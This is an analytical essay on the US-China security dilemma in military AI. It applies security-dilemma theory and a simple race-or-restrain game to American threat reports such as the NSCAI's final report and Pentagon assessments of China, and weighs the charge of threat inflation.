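# The US-China security dilemma in military AI: how each side's threat reports feed the other's build-up, and what could slow it

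## The security dilemma, and why military AI may sharpen it

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and their armed forces are building it into their weapons, intelligence and command systems. This software picks out objects in drone footage, proposes targets, steers uncrewed aircraft and submarines, and sorts intelligence for commanders. Each government also publishes documents that describe the other's progress in AI as a danger, and cites that danger to argue for more military AI of its own.

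In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, so that it responds in kind and both may end up worse off. Writers in both the United States and China apply the term to the competition over AI. Others object that the two governments want incompatible things, most visibly over Taiwan, and that fear is only a symptom of that conflict. This disagreement matters because a conciliatory gesture can encourage a rival that is driven by ambition, even if it would calm one that is driven by fear.

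### Herz, Jervis and the conditions that matter

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" early in the Cold War. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) begins with groups that live alongside one another with no higher authority over them. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, though it need not involve disorder. Each group must see to its own safety, so it gathers power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group fresh cause for alarm. The cycle continues even if every group wants only to be left alone, because none of them can be sure what the others intend.

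In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) of Tsinghua University in Beijing divides Herz's account into four elements (anarchy, mutual suspicion, competitive self-protection, and a loss of security for everyone) and looks for each in the present rivalry. Suspicion is the easiest to document. Washington's AI Action Plan refers to winning an AI race, American officials restrict technology exports to China on national security grounds, and Beijing sees the restrictions as containment. The evidence for a general loss of security is weaker. Xiao cites surveys that show a widespread sense of insecurity across nations, but the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East could explain that feeling even if AI played no part.

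Herz explained why the dilemma exists. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used two variables to explain why states sometimes cooperate in spite of it. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is whether current technology and geography make it easier to attack or to defend. Where attack is easier, a state that waits may lose everything to a rival that moves first, so even a peaceful government has reason to arm early and perhaps to strike early. The second is distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell defensive technology from offensive technology. A fixed fortress can only defend, but tanks can also attack, so a neighbour who counts them learns little about which purpose they serve.

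The two variables together give four possible worlds. In the most dangerous, attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, so states that want only safety behave much as aggressors would. If the weapons look alike but defence is easier, the dilemma remains but is milder, because a state can protect itself without reducing its neighbour's security as much. If attack is easier but outsiders can tell the weapons apart, an aggressor's purchases give some warning. In the safest world, defence is easier and outsiders can tell the weapons apart.

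Later scholars have complicated this scheme. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, formally models two states under anarchy and finds that a greater offensive advantage can, under certain conditions, lead to better outcomes. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that when defence is easy, every state has reason to buy defensive arms, whatever its motives. Buying them therefore doesn't show that a government is peaceful, and a peaceful government must make large concessions before others believe it. Montgomery concludes that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only if offence and defence are visibly different and neither has the advantage. Montgomery's cases include the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the arms control policies of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.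 If Montgomery is right, a state must take risks to reassure others in most circumstances, and technology that hides its purpose removes the one setting in which it could do so safely.

### Fear or aims

According to the spiral model, mutual fear is the main force behind a rivalry, so reassurance can calm it. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of this model. States that seek only security can compete and strain their relations even when each responds sensibly to what it can see.

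The deterrence model attributes the rivalry to one side's aims. According to the model, the other side can prevent pressure through strength but invites it by showing restraint. The model fits best where a revisionist state, which wants to change the existing order or borders, faces a status quo state, which wants to keep them. The usual example is Nazi Germany, whose neighbours did not face a security dilemma because their fears about its intentions were correct.

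If one government delays a new autonomous weapon, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, the effect depends on what drives the rivalry. If it is fear, the other government can relax a little and perhaps delay a programme of its own, but if it is ambition, the other government gains time to catch up. Budgets and hostile language are not enough to tell which motive is present, since a government may order the same drones out of fear or for conquest.

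*An Exploration of the Nascent AI Race Dynamics*, by Brown, was an early attempt to test the AI rivalry against the theory, using sources up to 2019. Brown set four conditions for a security dilemma: both states must be seeking security, they must accumulate capabilities as a guard against uncertainty, an action by one must visibly produce a reaction by the other, and the offence-defence balance must make conflict more likely. After examining speeches, government policy and think-tank reports, Brown concluded that the competition was not yet a security dilemma but was likely to become one, because the field was so young and an offensive advantage seemed probable. Brown also reports that Glaser reviewed the main criticisms of the theory and found merit in only one, that greedy states are the real cause of conflict. Supporters of the deterrence model would raise that objection about China,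 and many Chinese writers would raise it about the United States.

Huang (2020), in *智能武器* ("Intelligent Weapons"), argues that intelligent weapons will deepen the international security dilemma and make a new arms race unavoidable. Huang also predicts that they will strengthen the West's determination to expand the liberal order and to divert its domestic crises abroad. A Chinese official who accepted both claims would have reason to fear the arms race and to doubt that Chinese restraint would stop it.

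### A game with numbers

A simple game shows exactly how the models differ. Two states, A and B, each choose once whether to restrain their military AI or to race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers for each state are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that state.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
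| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Each state likes mutual restraint best, so it is worth 4. Racing alone brings a lead but costs money and carries risks, so it is worth 3. The worst outcome is to hold back while the other side races.

Let p be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A's expected payoff is 4p if it restrains and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, if it races. Restraining is therefore at least as good for A as racing only if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3.

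Suppose A's officials put p at 0.7. Restraint is worth 2.8 to them and racing 2.7, so they hold back. Then an official report on B's ambitions persuades them that p is closer to 0.6. Restraint falls to 2.4 and racing to 2.6, so A starts to race, although B has done nothing new. B's officials make the same calculation. They see A racing, stop expecting it to hold back, and race too. A's analysts can then accurately report that B is racing, although B started only in response to A. Each state ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

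A report can have the same effect without mentioning B's intentions. A loses 2 by restraining when B races (2 − 0) and gains 1 by restraining when B restrains too (4 − 3). The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, or 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3. Suppose a report convinces officials that falling behind in AI would be a catastrophe, worth −2 to them instead of 0. The loss grows to 4, the threshold rises to 4/5, and A races even at p = 0.7. Good defences lower the threshold, as in Jervis's account of the offence-defence balance. If A can protect itself well enough that restraining alone is worth 1, the threshold drops to 1/2, and A still restrains when p falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

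If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the rest of the original table stays the same, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing gives A 5 instead of 4 if B restrains, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same holds for B. Both end up with 2, though both would have preferred 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance works by raising p, but here racing is the better choice even for a side that is certain the other will restrain. Avoiding this outcome requires changing the payoffs, for instance by penalizing racing.

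A government might place a value of 5 on a lead because it wants to take territory, as the deterrence model supposes, or because it believes only a lead can keep it safe. The value by itself therefore does not prove bad intentions. Verbal reassurance will not be enough in either case.

The two states can sustain restraint if they play the game repeatedly and each threatens to race permanently once the other cheats. A state that cheats then gets 5 for one round and 2 in every later round, instead of a steady 4. Restraint holds if each state values the next round at least one third as much as the present one. This assumes that the other state detects cheating immediately. If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the cheat gets 5 twice, and the threshold rises from one third to about 0.58. Secrecy therefore makes an agreement harder to sustain, even when both governments would like to keep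 it.

Much of the disagreement over AI races is about which set of payoffs is correct. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and concludes that mutual restraint is in every participating state's interest because the race itself risks war. It cites a war game in which the states that had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. In the table's terms, this argument puts the value of racing alone below 4. The argument applies only partly to ordinary military AI. A better program for finding ships in satellite images gives a useful edge and is unlikely to provoke a preventive attack, so a government could reasonably value such a lead more highly.

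### What is different about AI

*Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, by the ethicists Regan and Davidovic (2023), gives the fullest account of how AI affects these calculations. It examines what a state owes to others while it prepares for war, and lists several properties of AI that could make a security dilemma more likely.

Whether a weapon uses AI depends on its software, which may not be evident from the outside. A drone looks the same in a photograph whether a pilot directs every movement or it finds targets by itself. Public statements add little information. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) found that governments and manufacturers of loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target, are often vague about what the targeting software can do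 and whether anyone has used its autonomous modes in combat. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that it is hard to establish where either military stands, while the American national security establishment worries about falling behind. Poor information and worry are a bad combination in the game above, because p is only an estimate and can shift easily when a government has little evidence.

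AI also changes quickly, so an accurate assessment may soon be out of date. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) separated two kinds of doubt about a new military technology: how a rival will use it, and how powerful it will become. In the 1930s the major powers knew broadly what radar, aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but none knew how armies would combine them until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War the doubt was about how powerful the other side's missiles would become. Meserole argued that AI creates both kinds at once, and suggested public demonstrations as a modest remedy. A demonstration such as a Chinese naval test of more than 50 drones gives a rival some idea of what tactics to expect, but the rival learns little from it about capabilities several years away.

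AI also has both civilian and military uses. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how the city government of Tianjin promoted dozens of models of undersea vehicle as suitable for both. They also note that the American firm Shield AI runs its V-BAT military drone on computing hardware that matches a small commercial module made by Nvidia. An outsider who finds such a module or vehicle learns almost nothing about intentions. But Meserole observed that open markets provide information about what AI can do, and warned that cutting commercial ties would remove that information and leave each side less certain of the other's capabilities.

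During the Cold War, governments came to share some understanding of what nuclear weapons could do and negotiated limits on that basis. Regan and Davidovic point out that states have little comparable experience with weapons that use AI. Two delegations negotiating limits on "autonomy" might not mean the same thing by the word.

Regan and Davidovic also expect AI to affect the offence-defence balance. A force that operates at machine speed may seem able to cripple a slower opponent before the opponent can respond, which makes striking first look attractive. Their claim that governments are likely to believe this is plausible. Whether AI actually favours the attacker is much less clear, since fast software can also help a defender spot and shoot down incoming drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that if machines replace soldiers at the front, an attacker will lose fewer lives and less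 political support by starting a fight. Small clashes between major powers would then become more likely, and any of them could escalate.

A commentary in China-US Focus warns that AI can also produce large quantities of false audio, video and news. Both countries are already watching for signs of the other's strategic intentions, and fabricated signs could unsettle them further.

Haste is the consequence that most concerns Regan and Davidovic. Before a military fields a weapon, engineers should check that it meets its specifications, that the specifications suit the task, and that operators can rely on it within known limits. AI makes these checks harder and more necessary. Current systems tend to be brittle, meaning that they fail outside the circumstances their designers planned for, and operators may not notice. Many cannot explain their recommendations in terms a person can follow, and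 the range of situations to test is immense. A government that fears losing the race has a reason to cut the checks short. If one of its weapons then malfunctions in a crisis, its opponent may be unable to tell whether the weapon acted on human orders. The opponent may assume hostile intent and respond to an attack that nobody ordered.

A danger of accidents ought to favour restraint. If the original table valued mutual racing at 1 instead of 2, the threshold for restraint would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. But a government must recognise the danger before it can weigh it, and a hurried programme skips the tests that would reveal it. Regan and Davidovic's mechanism is credible, but they argue from the nature of the technology and do not document a case in which either country fielded a weapon early out of fear of the other.

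They argue that governments should avoid describing their own systems as a source of decisive advantage and should stop declaring that an AI arms race is under way, because both claims encourage others to hurry. They also recommend confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their arms. A state could commit publicly to legal review and testing, publish how its testing process works while keeping the technical details secret, and agree on definitions with others. They acknowledge that advice on making AI weapons safe also helps a rival make them effective, so a government has to decide whether it would rather face a competent opponent or an accident-prone one.

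### The missile gap

The Cold War offers a well-known case of a mistaken estimate in an arms competition. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American policymakers came to fear that the Soviets were deploying such missiles faster than the United States was, and the supposed shortfall became known as the missile gap. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recounts how this fear pushed Washington to scale up its own missile programmes to catch up. By 1961 it was becoming clear that the United States was in fact ahead.

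The 2023 essay argues that American alarm about Chinese AI follows the same logic, and notes that a senior Microsoft executive had borrowed the phrase. The parallel is a fair warning, but it is weaker than it looks as proof that the false estimate caused the American build-up. The United States had been developing intercontinental missiles for years before Sputnik, and the Kennedy administration kept enlarging the force after it learned that the Soviets were behind. This order of events fits two explanations. The false estimate may have led to commitments that continued after it was corrected, or the broader rivalry and pressure from the armed services and Congress may have been enough to produce much the same force anyway.

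Satellite photographs exposed the missile gap error by letting analysts look for launch sites and count them. Analysts can count drones on an airfield the same way, but no photograph shows which software the drones run or how well it works. A mistaken estimate of a rival's military AI could therefore last longer than the missile gap did.

### From threat reports to arms racing

This theory leads to the thesis that official reports that name the other side as a critical threat feed arms races. A threat report is an official or officially commissioned document that describes another state as a danger. An arms race, in the strict sense, is competitive, faster-than-normal military growth in which each side responds to the other.

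Several writers have come close to this idea. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites an American commission's warning that US technological predominance was under threat, along with China's 2017 plan for AI development. It suggests that fear of Chinese leadership in AI could itself be a risk if it adds to a sense that the two powers are racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further. It argues that Americans now commonly describe a race with China to superintelligence as already under way, although China's public words and actions give little sign of one. Some of those who spread this story probably believe it, and others may be inflating the threat on purpose. Their motive hardly matters in the game above, because an honest mistake and a deliberate exaggeration lower p by the same amount.

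American officials' language hardened. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, collects examples in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior US defence department official, said there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it". By 2020 Will Roper, the US Air Force's chief weapons buyer, was warning about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

Scharre, however, rejects the label "arms race". *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) summarises the case: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a countable weapon, military spending on it is far below the abnormal growth that marks a real arms race, and the pattern looks more like an ordinary security dilemma. Whether drone spending has since changed this assessment is a separate question. The paper also distinguishes competition in which each side responds to the other from parallel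 modernisation, in which both buy new technology for their own reasons. This distinction challenges the security-dilemma thesis, because two armies that adopt AI in the same decade may be reacting to each other or may simply be adopting it because it now works.

A state can respond to a rival's progress with security measures that are not military. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, finds that the success of OpenAI's chatbot made Chinese leaders anxious about losing ground to the United States and also about ideology and the security of the regime. China responded with measures to regulate generative AI and preserve stability at home.

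The thesis holds only if a report changes what officials believe, or at least gives them an argument that secures funding. Their government must then buy weapons it would not otherwise have bought, or field them sooner. The rival must notice and respond with its own build-up, which provides material for the next report. Any of these steps can fail. Officials may commission a report to justify purchases they have already decided on. A report may also be right, in which case the danger it describes came from the other side's aims. A budget increase after a report appears is weak evidence for the thesis. A budget request that relies on the report is better evidence, as is a policy paper from the rival government that responds to the report by name.

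## American reports that name China

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in its defence act for 2019, according to The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI*. NSCAI's *Preface* says the commission was to advise the president and Congress on how to develop AI for national security. It delivered its 756-page final report in March 2021. The report is a good first test of whether threat reports feed a military build-up, because the commissioners named China as the rival, estimated what their recommendations would cost, and addressed them to Congress, which approves the spending.

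### The commission of 2021

The commission had 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Other members included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle, Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud computing business, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. It was a public body, but several of its members led companies that sell computing to the government.

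Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, wrote that America was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". They also described a contest of values, citing China's use of AI for surveillance and repression, and noted that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the great majority of the most advanced chips. ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation* quotes the report's warning that China has "the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade if current trends do not change, a condition that makes the forecast an argument for spending.

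In the game from the previous section, the letter hardly changes p, the chance that China holds back. It works by increasing the loss from falling behind.

NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* called for an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025, meaning that troops would have basic digital skills and the networks and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The goal was undramatic, but NSCAI argued for it in stark terms, warning in a January 2021 draft that a force without AI-enabled systems and concepts better than its adversaries' would be "outmatched and paralyzed by the complexity of battle".

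### Why the commission opposed a ban

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report, NSCAI declined to support a global ban on autonomous weapons. It gave three reasons. First, governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition, and any definition clear enough for a treaty might also cover weapons the United States already had. Second, nobody could check compliance, because few states would give inspectors short-notice access to the code in their weapons. Third, Russia and China would probably not comply, so a treaty would mainly constrain the countries that did. It added that allied forces might find it harder to fight alongside American forces if their governments signed and Washington did not.

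The argument about verification is the strongest of these, because undetected cheating undermines an agreement whatever China's aims are. The argument about empty promises needs evidence about China in particular, and the commission had less to support it. The commission noted that China had published nothing like the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, and judged that China probably lacked equivalent procedures, describing them as "secret, if they exist at all". Its most concrete example was the Blowfish A3, an armed drone whose Chinese manufacturer, Ziyan, advertised it as able to carry out autonomous lethal strikes. The advertising is weak evidence of what the drone can do, though it does show what Ziyan thinks buyers want.

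Elsewhere in the chapter, the commission was more hopeful about promises. It wanted Washington to press Russia and China to declare that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, even though nobody could verify this. It reasoned that a state would have less incentive to automate its launch decisions if it was confident that its rivals were not automating theirs. The commission called this a prisoner's dilemma, but its reasoning describes an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint and needs only enough confidence in the other. The commission therefore accepted that reassurance could work between these rivals on nuclear launch decisions, but not on autonomous weapons in general. It also recommended regular official talks with China on how AI might destabilise a crisis.

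Before the commission's final report appeared, Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) that its focus on competing with Chinese and Russian investment "only serves to encourage arms races". After the report came out, Noel Sharkey, the campaign's spokesman, predicted grave violations of international law in the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. The commission argued that a properly tested weapon, authorised by a human commander, can comply with the law. This answers Sharkey's objection but not Wareham's, because two armies can have an arms race even if all their weapons are lawful. The commission itself warned that competition could push states to field untested systems quickly.

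### What the commission asked for, and what it got

Schmidt and Work asked for $40 billion to expand federal AI research, which they called a modest down payment, and perhaps $35 billion to revive domestic chip manufacturing. They envisioned hundreds of billions in federal spending over the following years. NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense* proposed that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development, up from about $1.5 billion at the time. The commission's staff cautioned that these estimates had large margins of error because the source data were poor.

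Some of the commission's advice quickly became law. The commission counted more than 19 of its recommendations in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 (ExecutiveGov, 2021). Congress almost always passes this annual law, which sets Pentagon policy, so proposals that would fail alone can pass as part of it. The act took effect on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission's final report. Congress must have taken those recommendations from the commission's earlier reports, not from the famous warnings of March 2021.

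The government funded the commission's proposals unevenly. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress provided about $39 billion in incentives for chip factories, close to what the commission had suggested. The commission was only one of several influences on the act, since legislators had introduced an earlier version in 2020, and a shortage of chips for cars and heavy industry lobbying also added pressure. The proposal that looked most like an arms race, a rise in military AI spending to $8 billion, went largely unfunded for the first few years. The Pentagon's budget requests for 2024 and 2025 each listed about $1.8 billion for AI. Definitions vary between these totals, but a rise to $8 billion would be hard to miss.

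### The reports that return every year

A commission closes when its work is done, but other American reports on China are required by law every year, so a new one is not in itself a sign of new alarm.

For 25 years, Congress has required the Pentagon to report on China's military. The executive summary of the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) states that "China continues to accelerate its development of military technology, including in military artificial intelligence". The later chapter on technology is more measured. It lists Chinese investment in AI for uncrewed systems, intelligence gathering, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns, but describes the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, as "still developing the military theory, doctrine, and operational concepts for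 intelligentized warfare". The PLA uses this term for war in which AI is used throughout weapons, intelligence and command.

The Pentagon judged that Chinese language models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones during 2024, while China remained behind the West in the most advanced dual-use chips. It paid close attention to military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian economy and its armed forces, which gives the PLA a way to obtain civilian breakthroughs through conferences, research funds, state laboratories and industrial parks. The summary uses the word "accelerate", but the chapter gives no figure for Chinese spending on military AI and no count of AI systems in service, so it is better evidence of the direction of China's build-up than of its speed.

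The same Pentagon analysts also recorded China's fears, which are the other half of the spiral. They found that Beijing believes both American parties agree on containing China's rise, and that it regards American alliances and export controls as part of that effort.

The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment covers the whole world and gives AI less space. The 2025 edition ranked China as the top military and cyber threat and said that Beijing sought to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. The March 2026 edition calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). It also notes that AI is already used in combat. But Wang's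 *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (2026) lists the assessment's main concerns for the American homeland as drug cartels, migration and terrorism, with AI and quantum computing in a separate category of technological challenges. Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, told senators in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* that her briefing on the assessment fulfilled a legal duty.

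Congress founded the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to study relations between the two countries and advise lawmakers. In November 2024, the commission's leading recommendation was that Congress fund a programme to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The programme would be modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The commission also called for long-term contracts for AI and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need.

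This went well beyond anything NSCAI had asked for. NSCAI wanted armed forces that could use AI competently, which a rival could achieve too, but a crash programme to get there first implies that only one side can win. In the terms of the game, that raises the value of racing while the other side holds back, and it makes reassurance less effective. The case for such a programme also depends on China running the same race, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* found little public sign of that.

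In its next defence act, in December 2025, Congress required an AI Futures Steering Committee rather than creating the programme. Senior Pentagon officials on the committee will work out policy on matters such as evaluation (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). For its 2025 report, the commission held six public hearings, one of them titled "Made in China 2025—Who is Winning?", and heard from 50 expert witnesses (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2025).

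### Softer strategies, more AI

If threatening words drive the build-up, milder words ought to slow it. The change in American strategy since 2022 offers a rough test.

The US government's hard line on China dates from the 2017 national security strategy, which described China as a revisionist power seeking to supplant the United States in the Indo-Pacific. Kochegurov (2022) notes in *Formation of an Anti-Chinese Consensus among US “Think Tanks”* that no earlier national security strategy had used such confrontational language about China. The Biden administration kept to this view. Its 2022 security strategy called China "the only competitor with both the intent to reshape the international order" and, increasingly, the means to do so. That year's defence strategy made China the "pacing challenge", the standard against which the Pentagon plans its forces.

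The second Trump administration dropped that language in its security strategy of December 2025. It gave more weight to the Western Hemisphere and looked forward to mutually advantageous trade with Beijing, but still made deterring a war over Taiwan a priority. The defence strategy of January 2026 ranks defending the homeland first and deterring China, "through strength, not confrontation", second.

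The Pentagon's 2025 report on China contains both reassurance and warning. In the preface, the department says relations are stronger than they have been for many years, promises more contact between the two militaries, and adds, "We do not seek to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China." On the next page, it warns that China's military build-up has made the American homeland increasingly vulnerable. A Chinese official could reasonably read either page as the real message.

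Military AI did not slow down. Budgets are hard to compare because AI money is scattered across many programmes and drone budgets need separate treatment, but legislation is easier to follow. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies in the defence act that became law in December 2025, the same month as the softer security strategy. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Many aim to speed up its adoption, and others require standards and oversight. Also in December, the Pentagon was promoting a new AI service to its staff, with a press release that promised them "a decisive information advantage" (DefenseScoop, 2025). Regan and Davidovic advise governments to avoid this kind of boast.

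So official hostility fell while adoption continued, which counts against the simple thesis that the wording of reports sets the pace of adoption. This evidence is imperfect. Congress drafts a defence act over many months, so a strategy published a few weeks before the act of December 2025 had little influence on it. The reports also still warned about Chinese AI in their main text, and those warnings may be what matters to the people who write budgets. A simpler explanation is that by 2025 AI had become useful enough that the Pentagon would have wanted it even if China had been much friendlier.

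There is slight evidence of the opposite effect in China. The Pentagon reported slower Chinese production of nuclear warheads, and Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Beijing might feel less threatened than it had around 2021 and so see less urgency. The spiral model predicts such a slowdown when tension eases. But Zhao also suggested that China may have put internal reform first after a corruption scandal in its missile force. The case concerns warheads rather than AI, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership can yet say which explanation is right.

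### Following one claim

The thesis holds only if threat claims from foreign sources influence American budgets. The claim that China is preparing for "intelligentized" warfare can be traced most of the way from source to budget.

The American reports draw on real Chinese statements. Bresnick recounts that China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the PLA in 2017 to speed up military intelligentization, and that a 2019 defence white paper also addressed the subject. Liu Guozhi, a general formerly at the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, described intelligentization as a rare opportunity to overtake competitors. However, the PLA has never published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and Bresnick judges that the term's definitions are deliberately vague.

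In June 2019 Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, testified about Chinese military AI to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the testimony, and NSCAI used it as the source for its draft of January 2021. The draft's main text says that "China's theorists have called it 'intelligentized' war". A note citing Kania goes further, saying that the PLA "has developed a warfighting concept" with AI at its core. Almost five years later the Pentagon still described the theory and concepts as under development. Either NSCAI's note made an unfinished idea sound complete, or NSCAI and the Pentagon meant different things by "concept".

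NSCAI then used the claim to argue that the Pentagon had to adopt AI throughout its forces by 2025 because competitors were investing heavily in this new way of war. Its request for $8 billion a year is in the preceding chapter. No known budget document cites the claim, and the Pentagon's AI requests for 2024 and 2025 were far below that figure. The claim therefore became part of a spending proposal, but no available evidence shows that it led to a purchase.

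Advocates have continued to use the claim. In January 2026 The Washington Times (2026) reported on two writers who used "intelligentized warfare" and Chinese "command brains" to argue that the Pentagon must replace planning methods that still produce paper binders. The Special Competitive Studies Project, the commission's private successor, traced the claim's origins further back. At an event covered by George Washington University, the project's defence director, Justin Lynch, told reporters that the PLA had first studied how the United States fights with networks of precision weapons, and then built a theory for defeating those networks. He said China now wanted to move first in the next kind of war. If Lynch is right, the claim that alarmed Washington began partly as a Chinese response to American methods.

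American reports can also make a public Chinese essay sound like a leaked plan. In September 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper published an article by Chai Shan predicting that AI-enabled uncrewed aircraft would take the lead in future air warfare. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, translated the article and judged its views to be orthodox. By February 2026, The Washington Times (2026) was calling it "an internal Chinese military report", although it had appeared in a newspaper that anyone in China could read.

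### The charge of threat inflation

Critics accuse the American reports of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. They give several reasons, some stronger than others.

The most obvious concern about the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is its members' interests. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman told Tech Policy Press that the commission was not independent, since its members were largely current and former leaders of big technology companies, and argued that such work helps to create the enmity it claims to address. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control accused those companies of wanting a large share of the defence budget, in a post quoted by The Next Web (2021). According to EPIC, a privacy group, the commission's chair, Eric Schmidt, filed a 38-page financial disclosure when he joined, and the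 government refused to release any of it. When the commission closed, Schmidt, its vice-chair Robert Work and its executive director founded the Special Competitive Studies Project with money from a Schmidt fund. Air & Space Forces Magazine found that Work and another of the project's advisers, Michèle Flournoy, were also advising a company that sold AI to the government.

VentureBeat reported that two commissioners abstained on chapters where they might appear to have a conflict of interest. The successor project promised that lawyers would monitor its own conflicts. AI expertise was also concentrated in industry by 2018, so a commission without company executives would have known less about its subject. The industry ties are a good reason to check the commission's claims, particularly its remedies, which often involved buying more computing, but they do not show that its claims about China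 were false.

Kochegurov criticizes American think tanks for conformity on China. Reviewing reports from seven leading ones, from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the progressive Center for American Progress, Kochegurov found that nearly all saw China as a long-term rival and gave Washington similar advice. Official strategies then echoed the reports, but this does not show who influenced whom. Think tanks may follow the government as easily as lead it, and both may have been reacting to China. A Brookings Institution vice president attributed the consensus to Beijing's turn to a more assertive policy. Kochegurov works for the Russian Academy of Sciences, which is hardly neutral. Much of the advice in the survey concerns trade, alliances and domestic investment, and little of it concerns AI weapons.

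The most useful evidence for the charge comes from China. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and closely studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and scholars wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of the writers believed the PLA was behind the US military. They worried about poor military data, inadequate sensors, networks that might fail or be hacked in a major war, and weak standards and testing. Many also distrusted the technology and warned that unreliable AI could kill civilians, hit friendly forces or escalate a conflict.

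The American reports barely mention these complaints. The Pentagon's 2025 chapter on technology covers China's shortage of advanced chips, but not Chinese engineers' doubts about data, sensors or testing. The omission matters because a rival that distrusts its own systems may field them more slowly and may be readier to talk about safety. NSCAI did suspect that China lacked rigorous testing for AI weapons, and Bresnick found that Chinese experts had the same worry.

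Bresnick acknowledges limits to what the articles can prove. The Chinese experts who wrote them may not know about secret programmes, censorship may have removed the frankest criticism, and the collection stops at the end of 2022, just as large language models were becoming widely known. Chinese engineers may also have an interest in describing problems, because listing shortcomings can help them get research money, as it can in the United States. Most of the same experts still saw AI as a chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it.

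Defenders of the reports have three replies. The first is that intelligence agencies see secret evidence they cannot publish. That is true, and outsiders should allow for it, but they then have to trust claims they cannot check. Secret evidence misled governments before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although secret satellite photographs had earlier corrected the American belief in a missile gap.

They also point out that the Chinese programmes exist. China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi's first full year in power, and Chinese hackers have entered American infrastructure in ways that could disrupt the military in a war. These facts are worrying without exaggeration, and they are good evidence of growing Chinese power. They are weaker evidence about AI in particular, where the public reports describe investment and experiments more often than working weapons.

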